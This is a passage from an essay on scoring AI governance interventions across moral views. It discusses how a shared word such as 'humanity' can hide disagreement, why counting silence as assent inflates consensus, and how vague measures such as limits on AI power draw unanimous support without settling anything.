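Parties who all use the word "humanity" may have a bigger disagreement about what it means, because some definitions include successors to humans. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence built on Earth. A tester can check whether the parties agree only in words by asking each to name an action that the shared sentence forbids. If one party names a successor project that another is running, the tester should not record a plus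 for both.

Counting silence as assent can push almost any controversial measure past the threshold. In the main table, limits on superintelligence have four pluses and three silences, and the successor policy has five pluses and two silences. If every silence became a plus, both would have pluses from 7 of 10 views, or 70%. The two most disputed interventions would then pass, and the number of passing interventions would appear to rise from four to six with no new verdicts.

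Vague interventions pass because people can't tell what they would lose under them. ICESCO complains that existing AI principles claim to be universal but ignore local cultures, and that they are too general and abstract because their drafters wanted them to suit every sector. A seventh intervention called "responsible AI for the good of all" would get ten pluses without settling anything. Redesign 6b is also somewhat vague. Mass killing is already illegal, so the ban adds little unless governments also specify which projects it stops and who can agree to a handover on humanity's behalf.

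The perfect score for limits on AI power deserves the same suspicion. Hardly any moral view defends power that nobody can check, and the intervention does not specify where legitimate power ends. Suppose a law instead barred any company from owning more than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Someone with a person-affecting view might object that the cap would delay cures, and a Confucian might ask why a competent and benevolent institution should lose its authority. A tester who plans to recommend a law should score its actual terms, even though it may then lose some of the ten pluses.
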